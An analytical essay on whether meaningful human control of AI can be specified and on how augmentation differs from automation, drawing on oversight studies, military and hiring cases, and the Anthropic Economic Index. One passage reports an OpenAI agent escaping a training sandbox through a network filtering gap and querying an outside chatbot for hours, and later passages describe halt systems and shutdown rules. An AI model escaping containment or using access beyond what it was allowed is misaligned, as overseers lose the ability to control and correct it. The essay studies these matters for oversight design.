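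A tester could measure part of tracking by changing one fact at a time in a simulator. They could replace a cardboard box in the road with a child and see whether a driverless car brakes harder, then repaint a parked van and see whether the car wrongly changes its behaviour. Over many such tests, they could calculate how often the car reacts to relevant changes and how often it ignores irrelevant ones.

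It is difficult to decide which reasons are relevant, and whose. The passenger wants to arrive on time, a pedestrian wants to cross safely, and the city wants less traffic near schools. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn tracking into design requirements for cars that switch between a human driver and an autopilot, and compare tracking with an account of control that traffic psychologists already use. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also wants designers to be able to apply the framework, but argues that an ambiguity in it must be resolved first. The problem resembles the choice of a metric for individual fairness. A tester can measure how well a system responds to a written list of reasons, but cannot prove by testing that the list is right.

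Tracing is harder to specify than it looks because it requires a judgement about who can rightly be held responsible, as well as good records and a named person. Logs can provide evidence for that judgement but cannot replace it. An auditor could also ask the named person what the system can do, what it does badly and what they had the power to change. But a company can always name somebody. If it names a junior recruiter who had no say in buying the tool and had only 30 seconds for each application, the outcome can be traced to a person, but blaming that person would be unfair.

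### Evidence on overseers

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that oversight does not work. The paper examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that people must have discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of those 7 defines "meaningful" precisely, though together they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it.

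Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they do not. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from algorithmic advice, typically to detain people recommended for release.

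Some evidence suggests that human oversight can work. Staff who screened reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and the Danish recruiters in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* made AI recommendations fairer. Much of the research Green cites also concerns older and simpler tools than today's. That research is good reason for lawmakers not to assume oversight works, but it is weaker evidence that oversight can never work.

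In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested oversight directly. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which players could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

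Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

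Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one. This small influence was still enough to change who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

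The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the experiment supports that. It also casts doubt on relying on users' awareness of the risk, since people who knew that the generic model might discriminate followed it at least as much as others followed the fair model. But every user of the generic model received the warning, so the experiment did not test how they would have behaved without it.

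Gaudeul and colleagues describe their findings as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This seems to contradict the University of Washington experiment, in which people followed severely biased advice up to 90% of the time. One plausible explanation is that the qualified candidates in that experiment had equal credentials, so participants had little to go on except the advice, whereas the professionals in Italy and Germany could compare six characteristics and had opinions about all of them. A provider therefore cannot assume that a figure for automation bias from one task applies to another.

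### Why control might resist specification

These findings support a more general argument that nobody can fully specify human control:

1. People are too slow to prevent many of the harms that AI systems cause.
2. Overseers often know nothing about a case except what the system tells them.
3. Signing off on a decision is not the same as making it.
4. So a system can meet every item in a specification while nobody really controls it.

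The claim about speed is true of high-speed trading, but designers can often make a system wait, or have a person set limits in advance. However, a limit set in advance will sometimes be wrong for the case at hand.

Slow reactions are also often the organisation's fault. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of a training sandbox through a gap in its network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Better procedures can shorten such delays, and this one had little to do with human reflexes.

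The claim about knowledge is harder to answer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the models used only information that the professionals also had, so the professionals could hardly know something the models had missed. Designers can give overseers another source of information. For example, a doctor can examine the patient, and a recruiter can telephone the applicant. In interviews, the professionals said that they were better placed to judge an applicant's particular situation, but also that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A tester can measure whether overseers have enough information by planting errors and seeing how many they could detect with it. The reply is weaker where no person could check the work in a reasonable time, for example when a thousand agents rewrite a large program overnight. The overseer then has to rely on other software to check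 it.

Lawyers have partly clarified the difference between approving a decision and making one. European data protection authorities do not count a "token gesture" as human involvement. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. *Better Together* cites the case among rulings that connect human intervention with fairness. An auditor can check for rubber-stamping by looking at how long people spend on each case and how they handle planted errors. The override rate alone is a poor guide, because a rate of zero could mean either that the system is excellent or that reviewers are not reading the cases.

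The conclusion is therefore right if "fully" means that a specification must guarantee control in every case. No safety standard meets that demand either. A specification can still usefully rule out many kinds of pretended control, such as review by someone who has too little time, no other information or no power to refuse.

### The Minab strike

The public record is too thin to support using the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as an example of failed human control, although it is commonly cited as one. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored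 warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

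No official account has established whether the software proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike, how long they spent on it or what other information they could consult. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer on each by working in parallel or preparing targets in advance. If old intelligence was the main cause, a careful reviewer using the same files could have made the same mistake without any AI. If officials ignored warnings, the failure was in how they used the information they had.

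Amodei's statement could be true under any of these accounts, so it does not show whether the control was meaningful. The AI Act's oversight rules would not have applied, since the Act excludes military systems.

### Three recent commitments

OpenAI's commitment is the easiest to test. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, describes how isolation, monitoring and other safeguards are combined at each stage from training to release. One tool is a central system for stopping models in research. According to the company's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An assessor with access could order a stop at random times and measure the delay.

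The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene. In the September incident, the alert was acknowledged 15 minutes after the agent's first successful query. If staff had ordered a halt at that moment, the agent would have been online for almost 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Even so, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would have taken about 260 in that time. Halting the agent's output also may not stop a program it has already started.

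A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the delay in halting a model comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The halt works on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The halt covers research. When employees use a model in their daily work or the public uses it, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on filters. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to either stage.

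*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers how its models should behave, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Testers could give a model tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule and count how often it gives up. They would need many runs to rule out rare violations, and a model might behave differently if it recognised the test. There is little to test for now, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training when the article appeared and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

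The British proposal is the least specific. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A deadline for reporting incidents, for example, could quickly make disclosure testable, but "always keep control" can't be tested until the governments agree on whether it means approval, monitoring or the power to switch off. A vague text may be necessary to get many governments to sign, as it was for the OECD's principles.

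### When control makes a system worse

Human overrides improve accuracy only if the overseer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. An overseer who corrects half of the mistakes must spoil fewer than 50 of the 900 correct decisions, or 5.6%. If a better tool gets only 10 wrong and the overseer also corrects half of those, they must spoil fewer than 5 of the 990 correct decisions, or 0.5%. Overseers therefore need to be more selective as tools improve.

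The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were not that selective. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, and those who had advice earned no more than those who had none. But accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. An overseer who prevented five fatal overdoses and caused 20 short delays would lower accuracy but still be worth having.

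Overrides can also bring back bias that developers have removed. Green cites studies in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the algorithm widened racial gaps in detention. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices as much with a fair model as with no model. An employer can reduce this problem by checking overrides for patterns of bias, as it would check the tool, but this limits recruiters' freedom to overrule the tool.

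Control can also conflict with reliability. OpenAI designed Control Room so that research models stop producing output if Control Room itself fails. This prevents a fault from leaving models without a working stop function, but one broken system can then interrupt a lot of harmless work.

Green would move the main point of control to before an algorithm is used. A government agency would have to justify in writing why it wants to use the algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and could not start until the public had reviewed and approved the case. Agencies would then have to test whether overseers can do their job instead of assuming it, which is a clear advantage. The proposal would also stop agencies from using a human reviewer to excuse a bad algorithm. But approval in advance cannot help a person whose case the algorithm gets wrong a year later, who still needs someone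 able to review the case and change the result.

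## Whether augmentation can be told apart from automation

A translator who can reject any sentence in a machine's draft controls the result, but may still end up with less work or lower pay. Many people who want human-centric AI therefore want it to augment workers by increasing what they can do, and not merely to automate their work by doing it for them. The Dumfries House Principles, for example, call for AI to expand fulfilling work. A government or employer that wants augmentation has to know which tools augment people. Researchers distinguish augmentation from automation in at least four ways, and their definitions often conflict.

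### Engelbart's architect

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. This includes finding solutions faster and solving problems that previously seemed insoluble. In his example, an architect designs a building on a large screen with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls the architect's "clerk". The architect chooses the layout and specifies the walls. The computer draws the result and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

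In Engelbart's example, a computer "clerk" automates the glare calculation, and this augments the architect. Engelbart saw no conflict because he thought of every process as made up of smaller ones, down to single pencil strokes. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. By that standard, an architect who can no longer calculate glare by hand is still augmented if they and the clerk design better buildings together.

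### One translator, four definitions

Suppose a translator used to translate 10 pages a day at €30 a page and now edits 30 pages of machine drafts a day at €12 a page. Their daily income has risen from €300 to €360. After three years of editing, they have lost some fluency and can translate only 8 pages a day without the machine.

One way to classify the tool is by who performs the task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) proposes a five-level scale of human agency. At the first level the AI does the whole task alone, at the third the person and the AI are equal partners, and at the fifth the AI cannot work without continuous human involvement. The first two levels favour automation and the other three augmentation. The translator's tool fits automation if the task is drafting, which the AI does alone, but augmentation if the task is translating the contract, which the AI and the translator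 do together.

The coding scheme in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts help as augmentation only if it reduces human labour on a substantial part of the task. The translator's tool qualifies, since each page takes a third of the time. Engelbart's clerk would not qualify if the architect designed a better building but took just as long as before.

Economists usually distinguish augmentation from automation by looking at demand for the worker. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI complements people when it lets them do things they could not do before, which he calls augmentation, and substitutes for them when it copies what they already do. *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (2025) lists three effects on demand for labour. AI reduces demand by taking over some tasks, but it can also raise demand by creating new tasks for people and by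 lowering costs, since customers may then buy more.

The balance between these effects depends on the market as much as on the tool. Suppose 1,000 translators used to produce 10,000 pages a day, and each can now produce 30. They would all keep their jobs only if customers wanted 30,000 pages. If the lower price only doubles demand to 20,000 pages, 667 translators are enough. Each of them earns 20% more than before, but the other third have no work, and translators' total pay falls from €300,000 a day to €240,000.

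A definition by skill concerns what the person can do, which depends on whether they have the tool. The translator's output has tripled with the tool but fallen by a fifth without it. This drop hardly affects total output, because the translator would produce less than before only if the tool were unavailable on more than nine days in ten. Lost fluency matters more for quality, since a less fluent translator will probably miss more of the machine's mistakes.

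Finally, Anthropic classifies how people interact with Claude. The conversation counts as automation if the translator asks for a draft, and as augmentation if they write their own translation and ask Claude to check it.

| Definition | Verdict on the translator |
|---|---|
| Who performs the task | Automation of drafting, augmentation of the translation as a whole |
| Demand for the worker | Augmentation for this translator, automation for translators as a group |
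| Ability with the tool | Augmentation |
| Ability without the tool | A loss of skill, which neither word describes |
| Type of conversation | Automation if they ask for a draft, augmentation if they ask for a check |

A translation agency could therefore truthfully advertise the tool as augmentation while a translators' union truthfully called it automation.

Some researchers treat augmentation and automation as opposites. Across 430 occupations, *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) found a correlation of −0.79 between its augmentation score and an older estimate of each occupation's probability of automation, so occupations that score high on one tend to score low on the other. This doesn't rule out a single tool doing both, as the translator's tool does.

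### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index is the largest published body of data on how people divide work with AI. For its first edition, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude sort conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 into five types (*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, 2025).

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document | Automation |
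| Feedback loop | Passes on results, such as one error message after another | Automation |
| Task iteration | Asks for a draft, then for improvements | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |

Handa and colleagues classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation, but they could not see what people did with the results. A translator who asks for a draft and spends two hours correcting it in a word processor looks the same as someone who sends the draft straight to a customer. They acknowledge this and suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher. Translation also appears in both groups. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives a request for a French translation as its example of automation, yet nearly all of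 the validation conversations in the first edition, which count as augmentation, were about translation.

The totals depend heavily on how interactions are grouped. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analysed 3,364 task-level patterns from the Index and reported that 78.7% were augmentation, which it presented as a challenge to the idea of AI as a "job killer". That figure includes feedback loops, which made up 32.5% of the total. If feedback loops count as automation, as they do in Anthropic's own scheme, augmentation falls to 46.2% and automation becomes the majority. Either choice is defensible, because someone who pastes in error messages takes part in the work but may contribute little judgement.

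Labelling whole tasks also hides close results. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each task as augmentation or automation, depending on which accounts for more of its conversations. One task is labelled augmentation with 48.23% of its conversations in that group and 47.87% in automation. The remaining 3.90% were unclassified, more than ten times the gap between the two groups.

According to Anthropic (2026), the augmented share on the Claude.ai website was 56% in January 2025 by the company's later count, about 47% in August and 52% in November. PPC Land reported 53% for February 2026. For businesses that build Claude into their own software, however, *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that 77% of transcripts showed automation and 12% augmentation. By February 2026, automation in that traffic had fallen sharply and coding work was moving there from the website (Anthropic,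 2026). The website's figure alone is therefore weak evidence of whether AI use in general is becoming more or less automated.

The June 2026 edition gives no overall split between "augmentation" and "automation" in its main text, but it compares products. Anthropic (2026) found that producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, while producing a blog post in Claude Code, its programming agent, typically took a single human prompt. People can therefore move from "augmentation" to "automation" by switching products, even if they want the same article.

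In the same edition, Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who delegated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. This is only weak evidence against treating the automation label as a sign of harm to the user, because enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect more, and only 12% of the sample were women. Of all respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as others. Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill.

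### When people and AI work better together

Experiments can show whether a person performs better with AI, but the result depends on the comparison. Suppose a translator working alone scores 80 for quality, the AI alone scores 90, and the two together score 87. The AI has improved the translator's work, but the customer would get a better translation from the AI alone. Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* calls an improvement over the person alone "augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for a combination that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

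In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They registered their plan in advance and searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations according to Martech Zone. If results follow a bell curve, this gap puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results. The combinations usually did better than people alone, although Martech Zone wrongly describes them as worse than either alone.

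The losses came in tasks that required a decision, such as whether an image was fake. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating content, and they gained where people were already better than the AI. A plausible reason is that someone who is better than the AI can also tell when to overrule it. The Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment fits this pattern, because most of the professionals in it would have earned more by following the model every time.

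The translator both creates text and decides whether each sentence is good enough, so the meta-analysis does not settle this case. Its experiments also date from June 2023 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. People now outperform AI at fewer tasks, so the conditions for a gain have probably become rarer.

However, the way people and AI combine their work matters. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because the two made different mistakes. For example, if three diagnosticians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If a doctor reads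 the AI's answer before forming an opinion, the doctor's mistakes become less independent of the AI's.

### Breast screening and colonoscopy

The best evidence from real patients is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

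The AI in the trial clearly augmented radiologists if augmentation means helping them find more cancers. It also automated some of their work, because it sorted the scans by risk and most of them then needed one radiologist instead of two. Whether hospitals will want fewer radiologists depends on how many they lack now and on what else radiologists do. Brynjolfsson counts 26 other tasks in a US description of radiologists' work, such as comforting patients and planning care with other doctors. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

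The trial did not test whether radiologists became worse at reading scans without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined a similar question at four Polish centres that had started to use AI to point out growths in the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

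A fall of six percentage points within months is worrying, particularly among experienced doctors. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study justifies testing for skill loss elsewhere, but it does not establish how common it is.

AI can also take skilled work out of a job without making any worker less skilled. Anthropic estimated that the tasks people bring to Claude need 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the US economy. If AI took over those tasks, travel agents would plan fewer trips and spend more of their time on tickets and payments, while property managers would do less bookkeeping and more negotiating. These predictions assume that people stop doing every task they now use Claude for, which is unlikely because many still check the results.

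### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson argues that the choice between augmentation and automation affects who holds power. The name of his argument refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. The argument has four steps:

1. When AI augments workers, employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the wealth they help create.
2. When AI imitates workers, they lose that bargaining power to those who own the machines.
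3. Governments could redistribute the owners' gains, but people who depend on redistribution have little power to stop it from ending.
4. Wealth brings political influence, so the owners can make the arrangement permanent.

He thinks the market and the law push too hard towards imitation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to reorganise a business. In the United States, the top federal tax rate in 2021 was 37% on income from labour and 20% on long-term capital gains.

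Brynjolfsson also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation in the long run. In his example, if the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had free clay pots and leisure, but no modern medicine. This argument is persuasive for automation limited to existing products, but less so for AI that can also invent new ones.

His historical examples raise a difficulty for the theory. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and the number of pilots grew only because demand for flights grew faster still. If people had not wanted to fly more, the same engines would have put pilots out of work. Examining the engine therefore could not have shown whether it was augmentation in the economic sense.

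Recent evidence suggests that the same AI tool can help current employees while reducing openings for newcomers. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), interviewees at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that staff there produced more code and closed more sales per person, while junior roles made up a smaller share of technical hiring. By August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic sells these tools and is an unusual employer, so other companies may differ. If the pattern is general, surveys of employed people will miss much of the harm. Hiring fewer newcomers could also reduce the supply of future experts, since translators, for example, learn to edit partly by writing their own drafts.

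### Whether policy should favour augmentation

Brynjolfsson wants governments to remove the incentives for excessive automation without slowing technology. He would tax labour no more heavily than capital, and perhaps less. He would also subsidise training, because a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor. Some economists would go further and favour augmentation in research funding or public procurement.

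Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied that "one person's substitute is another's complement", according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap*. A translation tool may replace a translator and also let a small exporter sell abroad for the first time. A policy that discouraged the tool would protect the translator but hurt the exporter.

Automating part of a job can also make the rest more valuable. Anthropic cites an argument by Gans and Goldfarb (2026) that partial automation can raise workers' income as long as the job still includes essential tasks that AI cannot do. If customers will accept a legal translation only after a person has checked it, and few people can check it well, those people can charge more until customers trust AI to do the checking. A software update could therefore turn augmentation into automation in the economic sense, while a government that had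 approved an older version kept subsidising the tool.

Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that the distinction between augmentation and automation "can be trickier in practice" than in theory. He therefore prefers broad tax and training measures to rules about particular technologies. This works well for taxes, because a government can reduce the tax on wages without deciding whether a given tool augments workers. The policy may still have drawbacks, since a long-standing result in economics recommends lower taxes on capital than on labour.

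The answer does not help a procurement official choose between products. A hospital could specify the results it wants instead of labelling a product as augmentation or automation. For example, it could buy a system that detects growths in the bowel on condition that doctors still do some examinations without it, then compare their unaided detection rates from year to year. It could also track staffing and pay, and reconsider the contract after a major update to the system.
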